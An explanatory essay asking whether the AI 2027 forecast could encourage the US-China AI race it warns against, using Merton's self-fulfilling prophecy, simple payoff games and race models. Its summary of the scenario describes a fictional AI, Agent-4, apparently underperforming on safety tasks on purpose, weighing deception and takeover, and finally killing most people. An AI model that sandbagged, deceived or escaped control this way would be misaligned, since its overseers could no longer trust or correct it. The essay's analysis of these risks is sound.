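# Does the AI 2027 scenario encourage the AI race it warns against?

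## What is AI 2027, and why might it encourage a race?

AI 2027 is a forecast, told as a story, in which the United States and China race to build machines more capable than any human and people may lose control of them. The AI Futures Project, a small, donation-funded American organisation, published it online on 3 April 2025. Its authors hoped the scenario would not come true, but some critics object that the story could make it more likely, because officials and executives who read it might hurry to build such machines first if they conclude that a rival is about to gain an enormous advantage.

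The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on governance and scenario planning at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. When he resigned in 2024, he risked losing millions of dollars in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him. He is known as a forecaster mainly for a 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like". In it he predicted sweeping American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, more than a year before ChatGPT existed, but he also wrongly predicted a wave of AI-written propaganda. His co-author Eli Lifland held first place on the all-time leaderboard of a forecasting programme run by RAND, an American policy research institute. Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, which advises American policymakers, and Romeo Dean was a computer science student at Harvard.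 The fifth author, the blogger Scott Alexander, volunteered part-time and rewrote the others' material in a livelier style.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) say they wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking at each point what would happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, many times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out the decisions of companies and governments. More than 100 people gave them feedback, including dozens of experts on AI policy and dozens on the technology.

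The team wrote *AI 2027* for a wide audience. In his post introducing it, Kokotajlo hoped the story would "help us all prepare for what's ahead", and the team offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best rival scenarios. Alexander's hopes were more modest. In *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he wanted the story either to make very fast progress feel plausible or to get sceptics to explain exactly where they disagreed.

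### The story

The plot depends on three concepts. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at virtually every mental task. An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. This can happen because developers cannot write goals directly into a modern AI system. They train it by rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest, then infer from its behaviour what it has learned, and a system that lies well may earn the same rewards as an honest one. Racing means developing AI faster, or with less care, because a rival might get there first. A company is also racing if it keeps to its schedule but drops a month of safety tests to stay ahead of a competitor.

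The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants. By the end of that year OpenBrain, the fictional leading American AI company, is concentrating on AI that can do AI research, so that each model helps to build the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the speedup with a multiplier. At 1.5, a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September. Meanwhile, the Chinese government starts to pool its researchers and chips to support DeepCent, the fictional Chinese leader, which has far less computing power. In February 2027 China steals OpenBrain's best model by copying its weights, the numbers that make up a trained network. The United States responds with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan.

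By September OpenBrain has Agent-4, a system better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 does better on some safety-research tasks after testers add random noise to it, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose, and probes of its internal activity find many signs of it thinking about deception and takeover. None of this proves that Agent-4 is misaligned, but a whistleblower leaks the researchers' worries to the *New York Times*. With DeepCent two months behind, a committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's interests, the American government gives that successor increasing authority in order to beat China, and in 2030 misaligned AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4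 against continuing. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and builds a superintelligence that obeys a small American committee, which then settles with China from a stronger position.

### The objection

The strongest short version of the objection is that a powerful reader could finish AI 2027 believing that the other side will race no matter what anyone does, that the winner will take everything, and that nobody can stop the process. A reader who believes this has little reason to hold back. The three beliefs come from different parts of the work, and a critic has to make the case for each.

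The plot of AI 2027 gives readers reason to believe in a determined rival. In the story, the Chinese government is fully committed to AI from mid-2026, and by the time an American committee votes on whether to keep running Agent-4, China has stolen one model and is close behind the next. Those who want to keep Agent-4 running argue that a slowdown would give up the American lead unless the government sabotages the Chinese project or negotiates a last-minute treaty, and both seem far-fetched to them. The AI Futures Project wrote in its summary that having China only a few months behind "pressures the U.S. to press forward despite warning signs of misalignment". It was describing a trap, but an official in Washington could read this as a description of an adversary. An official in Beijing could also see an adversary in the story, since the White House orders up plans for military strikes on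 Chinese datacentres. A hasty reader may well remember the theft but forget that the Chinese leaders also ask for a treaty.

In AI 2027, even a short lead is valuable because AI speeds up AI research. By September 2027, OpenBrain is making about a year of ordinary algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, two months of work would be worth more than eight years of ordinary progress, at least until the research ran into diminishing returns. Early critics doubted that one company could pull so far ahead. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* replies that AI research would speed up so much that a company only a few months ahead would end up with far stronger systems than its rivals. The project's summary concludes that the leading country will by default gain a decisive military advantage, meaning a lead large enough to overpower every rival, and that the race will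 end in war, a deal or "effective surrender".

A defence ministry that believed this would want superintelligence early, provided it also believed it could control it. AI 2027 is plainly not meant to suggest that it could, since in the race ending the United States stays ahead of China and almost everyone dies. The scenario therefore encourages a race only among readers who accept its claims about power but doubt its claims about misalignment. That combination is plausible. OpenBrain's leaders hold roughly this view in the story, and Kokotajlo and colleagues report in a footnote that most of the people they had spoken to at leading AI companies did not expect to need to slow down at all.

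The future in AI 2027 seems inevitable more because of how the authors tell the story than because of what happens in it. Saffron Huang, a researcher who works on AI and society, made this complaint soon after publication. In *The Future is Constructed, Not Predicted*, she argued that the authors made the near future look "basically inevitable" by stressing accuracy and their forecasting credentials in a very specific narrative, while only a footnote stated their hope that these events would not happen.

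The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), a reprint of a *New York Times* column from launch week, quotes Kokotajlo predicting AI "better than humans at everything by the end of 2027 or so". The team's views were less definite. By publication, Kokotajlo's median date for the takeoff in AI research had moved to 2028, other members of the team had later dates still, and Alexander suggested treating the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year, with medians somewhat later. Most of these qualifications were public from the start, but they sit outside the narrative, which is the part people remember.

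The two endings help less than one might expect, because they share everything up to October 2027, by which time both governments are racing hard. They show that a decision can change the outcome, but not how the race itself might have been avoided. The authors wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, and added the slowdown ending afterwards to show something more hopeful.

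Belief that the race is inevitable matters to the objection because people who hold it see no alternative to racing. An official who feared China and wanted the prize might still try for a treaty if one seemed possible. Similarly, OpenBrain is racing American competitors as well as DeepCent, and an executive at one of these companies who thought the race was inevitable could decide that the only choice left is whether to lead it.

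### What would show the objection right

The objection is right if AI 2027 makes people race more than they would have if nobody had written it. It would be some evidence of this if an official cited the story while arguing for fewer safety checks, or if a company moved up a training run after its leaders read it. Comparing readers with similar people who had never come across the story would give better evidence, but this is much harder to do for cabinet members than for the general public.

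The existence of an AI race is not, by itself, evidence that AI 2027 encouraged it. Companies were competing hard before the scenario was published in April 2025. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that the heads of three leading developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had all predicted artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work) within five years, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had announced superintelligence as the company's aim. The column in The Star mentions "Situational Awareness", an earlier report by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, which had circulated widely in policy circles. An official who came to believe in a race with China could have got the idea from that report, a company's lobbyists or an intelligence briefing.

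The accuracy of AI 2027's predictions would not show whether it encouraged a race. If American and Chinese laboratories end up behaving much like OpenBrain and DeepCent, AI 2027 may simply have forecast well. Kokotajlo's 2021 post anticipated the export controls on chips, and nobody supposes that it caused them. AI 2027 could also get every date wrong and still have persuaded a few influential people to hurry.

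Another difficulty is that the story may leave some readers wanting to beat China and others wanting a treaty with it. The objection succeeds only if the push towards racing outweighs the push towards restraint, with readers weighted by how much influence they have over the race. By the AI Futures Project's count, almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks of publication, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss the story with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Video adaptations later drew millions of views, according to 80,000 Hours. Most of those people have no say over how fast anyone builds AI, but the story has also reached a few who do. Members of the team gave a talk at OpenAI, and Vice President JD Vance said that he had read the story.

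## How can predicting a race help to cause one?

Some predictions change what they predict because the people they describe hear them and act. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave this effect its usual name in his essay *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He observed that predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't alter its orbit, but a rumour that a bank is about to fail may be enough to make it fail.

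### The bank run

In Merton's imaginary example, the Last National Bank is sound in 1932, and much of its money is in assets it can quickly turn into cash. One Wednesday, a rumour that it is insolvent brings a crowd of depositors to withdraw their savings. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everybody at once, so each withdrawal makes the remaining savings a little less safe, and people who trusted the bank on Tuesday now have good reason to withdraw theirs. By the end of Thursday, the withdrawals have made the rumour true.

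A self-fulfilling prophecy, as Merton defined it, begins with a false belief about a situation. The belief leads people to behave in a new way, and the new behaviour makes the belief true. If a bank is already insolvent, a rumour of its insolvency is an accurate warning, not a self-fulfilling prophecy. Likewise, AI 2027 is self-fulfilling in Merton's sense only to the extent that the United States and China would not have raced without it.

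The philosopher Karl Popper later called much the same thing the "Oedipus effect", according to the handbook chapter *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009). The name suits warnings particularly well. In the Greek legend, Oedipus's parents abandon him as a baby because of a prophecy that he will kill his father. Because he grows up elsewhere, he does not recognise his father when they quarrel years later, and he kills him.

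One of Merton's shorter examples resembles an AI race. The representatives of two countries believe that war between them is "inevitable", so each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" moves of its own. Their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to bring it about, even if neither country wants it.

Merton also saw that a self-fulfilling prophecy is hard to expose as false afterwards, because the prophet can cite events as proof of having been right from the start. Suppose China starts a crash programme to build superintelligence only because the United States has started one. An American who had predicted the Chinese programme would look far-sighted, and few people would ask whether China would have started one otherwise.

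Merton tried to answer that question for racial discrimination, the case he cared about most. White trade unionists of his time kept Black workers out of their unions on the grounds that Black workers broke strikes. Merton replied that workers whom the unions shut out had few other ways of getting a job. His evidence was that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from the industries where unions had begun to admit Black members. If strikebreaking stopped when the exclusion did, the exclusion had probably caused it. This kind of test is much harder to run on two nuclear powers.

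### When a forecast defeats itself

A prediction can also change people's behaviour in a way that stops it from coming true. Merton calls this a "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote, though most people now call it a self-defeating prophecy. For example, if a radio station warns of a traffic jam on the motorway, enough drivers may take another road that the motorway stays clear. AI 2027 was written in the hope of a similar effect. Whether it has one depends largely on what its readers are able and inclined to do.

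A forecast has no effect on an outcome that its readers can't influence. Huang's interviewer gave the example of people who predicted the next pope but had no influence on the result. Huang's own example was venture capital, where excitement about a technology attracts money that helps the technology win its market. AI 2027 is much closer to the venture capital case, since its readers include people at the companies and in the governments it describes.

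A forecast's effect also depends on which action it encourages. People who expect a flood move their furniture upstairs, which reduces the damage, but people who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money, which can cause the failure. A forecast about superintelligence could have either effect. An official who decides that nobody could control such a system has a reason to want a treaty, while one who decides that the other side will have it in a few months has a reason to hurry.

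Finally, people may act together or alone. The depositors would all be better off if they agreed to leave their money in the bank, but they have no way to make such an agreement or to trust one. Each acts alone, and every withdrawal makes it more dangerous for the others to wait. The drivers also act alone, but their forecast defeats itself because each driver who leaves the motorway makes it more attractive for the next to stay. Arms races are like the bank run, because every step one side takes makes it riskier for the other to hold back.

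Huang compared AI with climate change, where warnings of disaster come with institutions for joint action because countries have to coordinate to cut emissions. Huang saw very little such coordination in AI 2027.

### A race in numbers

A simple game shows how a forecast can start a race between two governments that would both rather avoid one. Each government either restrains its AI development or races. The scores below are invented and measure how much one government likes each result. The other government's follow the same pattern.

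| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **We restrain** | 4 | 0 |
| **We race** | 3 | 2 |

Both governments do best if both hold back. A government that is certain its rival will hold back will do the same, because 4 is better than 3. A government that is certain its rival will race will also race, because 2 is better than 0. Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each side will cooperate if it is sure enough that the other will.

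Let *p* be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraint scores 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its average score is 4*p*. Racing scores 3 with probability *p* and 2 with probability 1 − *p*, so its average score is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which happens when the chance that the rival restrains is greater than 2/3.

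Suppose a government begins with *p* at 0.75. Restraint is worth 3 and racing 2.75, so it holds back. Then its leaders read a persuasive story in which the rival races, and *p* falls to 0.60. Restraint is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so the government races. Its aims have not changed, and it still prefers mutual restraint. If the rival reasons the same way, both governments race and each ends up with 2 instead of 4.

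The story has this effect only on a government that was fairly close to the threshold. If *p* had fallen from 0.95 to 0.80, the government would have kept restraining itself, and if *p* had started at 0.50, it would have been racing before the story appeared. The effect can also run the other way. A government struck by the Chinese leaders' request for a treaty in AI 2027 might raise *p* from 0.60 to 0.75 and switch from racing to restraint.

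A forecaster who disapproves of the race can still help to cause it. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that AI 2027 predicts a race between the United States and China without endorsing it. The distinction is fair, but a government estimating *p* wants to know what its rival will do. A story that deplores the race can lower its estimate of *p* as much as one that supports the race, unless the story also persuades the rival to hold back.

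The argument depends on racing alone being worse than mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Racing would then be worth 2 + 3*p*, which is more than the 4*p* from restraint for every possible *p*. Each side would race even if it trusted the other, so a forecast could not start a race by destroying trust. Anyone who thinks the race for superintelligence is a prisoner's dilemma therefore has much less reason to worry about this effect of AI 2027.

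In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the AI race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that raced would raise its own risk of a great-power war, of losing control of its AI and of undermining liberal democracy. Whether they are right depends on how much a state would gain by winning and how likely a catastrophe is.

It is easy to mistake one game for the other if you only watch what people do. The blogger worldspiritsockpuppet points out in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that many people can be building AI very fast even when speed isn't each one's best selfish move. People who confuse the two situations may stop trying to coordinate, because they presume that everyone else is committed to winning whatever happens. In the assurance game, a government might race because it wants to win, or because it doubts that its rival will hold back.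 An outside observer would see the same datacentres going up in both cases, but only the second government would stop if it got a credible promise.

### When both sides have read the story

So far each government has thought only about its rival's plans. But AI 2027 is a public website, so each government knows that its rival can read it too.

Suppose that American officials read the story, find its account of China unconvincing, and still put *p*, the chance that Beijing will restrain itself, at 0.75. Then they realize that Chinese officials may have read it too and been convinced by its account of America. If there is a one-in-five chance that the story will make China race when it would otherwise have restrained itself, *p* falls to 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The Americans now race because of a story they don't believe. With a starting *p* of 0.75, any chance above one in nine would have the same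 effect.

The Chinese can make the same calculation about the Americans, and each side can then worry about what the other is worrying about. It therefore matters whether a forecast is common knowledge, meaning that everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. If the White House received a secret forecast of a Chinese sprint, American trust might fall, but Beijing could not react until it noticed a change in American behaviour. If the forecast is public, both sides can start reacting to each other's expectations before either has done anything. Likewise, a depositor who knows from the accounts that the bank is sound should still join the queue if she expects her neighbours to panic.

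This kind of doubt favours racing, because a government that races scores at least 2 whatever its rival does, while one that restrains itself may score nothing. If each side thought the other equally likely to race or hold back, restraint would score 2 on average and racing 2.5.

Still, a popular story can at most make it common knowledge that people have read it, which doesn't show whether they believed it or which part they believed. In the race ending of AI 2027, almost everyone in the United States and China is killed. If each government knew that the other took this ending seriously, each would have more reason to expect restraint. Governments can also create reassuring common knowledge on purpose, by signing treaties in public and letting inspectors check compliance.

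Writers on AI have repeatedly warned that rivals may react to how people talk about the technology. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* warns Americans who talk about dominating the world through AI that China might believe them and act pre-emptively. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, do not think that China is clearly racing now, but they say it may feel compelled to start if the story of a race becomes widely accepted.

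### Race talk as a danger in itself

AI researchers were discussing this problem more than seven years before AI 2027 came out. In 2017 the Chinese government announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American politicians and defence contractors began to speak of a race. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) responded to such talk in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They accepted that it reflected something real, since companies were competing for a small number of talented people and states were announcing large ambitions. But they treated the story of a race as a risk in its own right, in addition to any actual race. The dangers they examined included a stronger incentive to cut corners on safety and governance, and a greater chance of conflict. They also looked for ways to describe the rush to build powerful AI that might encourage cooperation instead.

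Others soon made the same argument. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of AI ethics guidelines, cites the Cambridge paper and concludes that a race makes safety precautions and dialogue less likely, whether the race is "a mere narrative or a harsh reality". *Killer Apps* (2019), from the Washington defence think tank CNAS, argues that the emerging narrative of an AI arms race is wrong about where the danger lies and creates new dangers.

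Talk of a race can do harm at home even if the rival never hears it. A safety team that asks for three more months has to explain why its company can wait, and this is harder when everyone in the meeting believes a competitor is close behind. The team may lose the argument even if no such competitor exists. Legislators considering a rule on testing face the same kind of pressure.

Talk of a race can also weaken cautious people on the other side. In July 2025 the American government published an AI Action Plan that opened by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when it came out. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that a Chinese participant there said the plan made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but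 it describes something that the game leaves out. Each government contains factions with different values of *p*, and what one government says can decide which faction wins an argument in the other.

The people discussed so far talk up a race because they want to win it. Some critics think that warnings of doom have a similar effect. Nature's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argues that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it, and that this benefits technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulating them. If that is right, a story like AI 2027 may add to the pressure to race even though its authors wrote it to alarm people, because describing a machine as powerful enough to kill everyone can also make it seem worth having.

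### "The Most Dangerous Fiction"

Ó hÉigeartaigh made a much stronger claim in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

He took superintelligence seriously. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him on the assumptions behind a decisive lead, including that AI can speed up AI research and that beyond some point the leader can keep its advantage indefinitely. He called it plausible that AI would reach such a point. But he disputed the belief that China was already racing for that lead, and Transformer quotes him as saying that "the world should not be lost on the basis of a fiction". He thought the belief was dangerous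 because it could make itself true.

The evidence that China's race is a fiction is fairly good, at least for public behaviour. The Transformer article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, does not mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence. It is mostly about spreading useful applications through the economy. A five-year plan that Beijing released in March 2026 says that China will explore ways of developing general AI, but in cautious terms. In AI 2027, the Chinese government centralises computing power to help DeepCent, but the real government had made no concerted move to do so. Chinese developers also had much less money. Zhipu AI, one of the best known, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

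According to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman warned American spy agencies in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

There is evidence on the other side too. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build artificial general intelligence, and Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. Published plans reveal little about secret programmes. A government short of advanced chips might also play down a goal it cannot yet reach, then pursue it once it has the chips. Even so, Rendall and colleagues revisited the question in October 2026 and found that China did not yet seem bent on a race. They also doubted that the United States had consistently acted as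 if it were in one, since it had repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China.

Ó hÉigeartaigh also argued that policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it. Rendall and colleagues think this complacency may lead governments to underestimate the danger of AI that escapes human control, but also makes them less likely to attack a rival to stop it from developing superintelligence first. A story vivid enough to end the complacency would make governments more alert to the danger, but also more likely to attack.

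### If the rival really is racing

If Ó hÉigeartaigh is wrong about China, however, silence would leave people unprepared for a real race. A country that restrains itself while its rival races gets the worst result in the table, and a truthful warning would have prevented this. People can fear this outcome without thinking that China is racing today. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Amadori and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that he expected the Chinese Communist Party to be a formidable adversary "if and when" it mobilised.

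The game gives a rough idea of how much harm each mistake would do. The Americans score 0 instead of 2 if China is certain to race and nobody warns them. If both countries would have restrained themselves but a false alarm sets them both racing, the Americans score 2 instead of 4, so they lose 2 points in either case. An American official who cared only about the American score, and who expected any public warning to lead to racing, would therefore want the warning if China was more likely than not to be racing already. Someone who cared about both countries would be more reluctant, because the Chinese also lose 2 points in a false alarm. The disagreement about whether to publish the forecast is therefore partly a disagreement about the Chinese government's intentions.

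Even if careful forecasters kept quiet about a possible race, officials would still hear about it from companies that want contracts or lighter regulation. Briefing officials privately would avoid alarming the rival, but outsiders could not check whether the briefing was accurate.

Real governments can do more than race or hold back. A country that believes the warning could protect its model weights from theft, or pay for ways to check activity in foreign datacentres, without building anything faster. Merton thought that a self-fulfilling prophecy stops coming true only when people give up the belief that started it, and he doubted that telling them the facts would usually be enough. The unions he wrote about changed the facts by admitting Black members. Governments made bank runs much rarer by insuring deposits, so ordinary savers no longer lost anything by waiting to withdraw their money.

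Inspections could do something similar for an AI race. Suppose they exposed a cheating rival early enough that the country holding back would score 1 instead of 0. Restraint would then be worth 1 + 3*p* and would beat racing whenever *p* was above one half. The government whose trust had fallen to 0.60 after reading the story would score 2.8 by holding back and 2.6 by racing, so it would hold back.

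## If superintelligence brings decisive power, does it make sense to race?

Mutual restraint can hold in the assurance game only because racing alone scores 3, one point less than restraining together. People who favour a race usually think 3 is much too low. If the first country to build superintelligence could overpower every other, a rival's restraint would look like a chance to build it first.

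### What the argument needs

The argument for racing is that superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage and no country can safely let a rival have one, so a country that might come first should try to. Katzke and Futerman quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote that those with superintelligence would "wield complete dominance" over those without it. They also note that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence. Anthropic published a milder version of the argument in 2026, saying that democracies must lead in AI and that their main task is to avoid squandering their existing advantage.

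Racing makes sense only if four other things are also true. The first is that the lead lasts long enough to use. If progress is gradual, the runner-up reaches the same point a little later, and nobody gets far ahead. A rival can also steal the lead. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project leaked secrets to the Soviet Union, and that stolen model weights would let a rival close much of the gap at very little cost.

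The lead also has to turn into power over other states. Against a nuclear-armed country, that means being able to stop it from retaliating, because a state that can still destroy a few cities can resist coercion. Better drones or faster economic growth would not be enough.

Winning the race benefits a country only if it can control its own AI, since otherwise the AI holds the advantage. The country's rival also has to let it win, but a rival that expects to be overpowered next year has a strong reason to attack before then.

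If each of these conditions has an 80% chance of holding when the ones before it do, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. Losing control of a superintelligence, which may mean losing everything, is also a worse failure than wasting money on a lead that fades. A supporter of racing can answer that 41% is enough if the alternative is letting the rival try, so the argument depends on how racing changes the odds.

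### Trading safety for speed

Racing makes it harder to control the AI that results. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a small mathematical model to explain how.

Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, teams differ so much in capability that reducing safety seldom changes who wins.

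The model also includes enmity, *e*, which measures how much each team minds another team winning. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's does and 0 if there is a disaster. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ, the runner-up can overtake a leader with safety level *s* only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the runner-up, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the chance of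 disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5 and the gap stays the same, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

Every team in this model knows exactly how much risk it adds when it drops a precaution, but drops it anyway. A story that convinced every laboratory that misaligned AI could kill everyone would therefore not stop the teams from dropping precautions unless it also made them less hostile or helped them reach an agreement.

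More surprisingly, Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes the race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for a race between two teams:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everybody knows everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| **µ = 1, enmity 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **µ = 1, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **µ = 2, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

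The race is safest when no team knows any team's strength, including its own. A team that knows it is weak has to take risks to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival just behind has to take risks to stay ahead. If teams already know their own strength, learning their rivals' strength can raise or lower the danger, depending on the enmity between them and how much skill matters. Extra teams usually raise the danger. Under the conditions in the top row, five ignorant teams would have an 80% chance of disaster instead of 50%.

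A forecast gives developers information about their rivals. In AI 2027, OpenBrain leads DeepCent by about two months at the moment of decision, and a leader who believed the real gap was that small would have reason to accept less safety. A forecast of a wide gap would have the opposite effect. The parallel with the model is loose, though, because the model's teams have accurate information and a forecast may be wrong. Those teams also can't stay out of the race, sign a treaty or attack one another.

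Whether racing makes sense also depends on the cost of safety. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that America has about ten times China's computing power and that the safety rules being proposed at the time would cost perhaps 1–2%. If that is right, dropping those rules would gain almost nothing, and the real race resembles the model with a very large µ. The estimate does not cover a halt of several months near the end of the race, which is what the committee in AI 2027 has to vote on.

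### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, the racer's assumptions that superintelligence brings a decisive advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They then ask how such a state would react to a rival building superintelligence.

Superintelligence is decisive only if it can defeat a nuclear deterrent, so China and Russia would have to treat an American project as a threat to their existence and would consider attacking it. A cyberattack or a conventional strike on datacentres and chip factories might set the project back without an all-out war, and they could hope that the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict. Rendall and colleagues think a race would make a crisis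 in the Taiwan Strait more likely to lead to war.

Better security does not solve the leader's problem, because rivals who can no longer keep up by stealing its work may have only force left to stop the leader.

Katzke and Futerman see three ways a country could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then they would not be racing, so the country would have no reason to race either. It might hide its project, but that would be very hard because the project needs enormous datacentres. Or its rivals might think they could win, but only if the race was so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

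They dismiss the case of the unaware rival too quickly. An American official could believe that China is not racing now, fear that it will start later, and want to finish first. That plan works only while Beijing remains unaware, and a widely read forecast about American superintelligence makes that less likely. They also assume, unrealistically, that the rival is certain superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. A government that put the chance at 20% might spend heavily on AI without considering an attack on a nuclear power. The trap therefore applies most strongly to governments that fully believe the case for racing.

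Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI that could defeat any army could also defeat the army of the country that built it, so losing control of it would be as bad as losing the race, or worse. This is hard to dispute if the advantage is decisive. They also argue that such an advantage makes losing control more likely, because an AI that surpassed every rival would probably have to improve faster than anyone could develop ways to control it. This second claim is less certain. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and a leader far enough ahead could stop and check its work.

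Even if a country kept control of its AI, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, which would make a coup much easier. Katzke and Futerman think this undermines the claim that America should race to protect liberal democracy. It gives American voters a good reason to object to racing, but it may not persuade the officials who expect to be in charge, or Chinese leaders, who have no liberal democracy to protect.

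They illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with scores of 10 if both sides show restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race, and 0 for showing restraint while the rival races. If *p* is again the chance that the rival shows restraint, restraint has an expected score of 10*p* and racing has 1 + *p*, so restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine. With these scores, a treaty would be worth keeping even if inspectors could miss many violations.

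The argument depends mostly on the gap between 10 and 2, however, and a supporter of racing would dispute that gap. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example in which a rational state goes ahead. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. It considers both outcomes equally bad, so it accepts the 10% risk and builds. But an agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project from 20% to 5% would reverse the decision, even if American officials stayed just as selfish.

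Katzke and Futerman think such an agreement would be easier to check than one covering all AI. Inspectors could look for a few huge training centres without monitoring ordinary business and military uses. They admit that checking would get harder if developers could spread a training run across many sites or needed much less computing power.

### A bigger prize and a deadlier race

AI 2027 contains both a claim about power and a warning about misalignment. The two change different scores in the original game:

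| Score for us | Original game | Bigger prize | Bigger prize, deadlier race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both restrain** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Only the rival races** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Only we race** | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| **Both race** | 2 | 2 | −10 |
| **Racing pays if *p* is** | below 67% | anything | above 91% |

For a reader who takes only the claim about power from the story, racing while the rival holds back has a payoff of 5. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, so racing gives a higher payoff whatever the rival does.

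People in the industry sometimes reason this way about their own careers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to overtake him at the work he loves. He wrote that if he slacked off or sabotaged a training run, other companies would make him obsolete anyway, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race".

A reader who also believes the warning lowers the score for a mutual race from 2 to −10. Racing now scores 5*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 15*p* − 10, and restraint still scores 4*p*. Racing is better only when *p* is greater than 10/11, meaning the rival is more than about 91% likely to hold back. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

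In the game of chicken, news that the rival is more likely to race makes a government more careful. If *p* falls from 0.95 to 0.80, the score for racing drops from 4.25 to 2, while the score for restraint drops only from 3.8 to 3.2, so a government that was about to race holds back. In the original game, lowering *p* could only encourage racing. The same account of a determined China can therefore encourage racing among readers who think the danger is modest and discourage it among those who think it is extreme.

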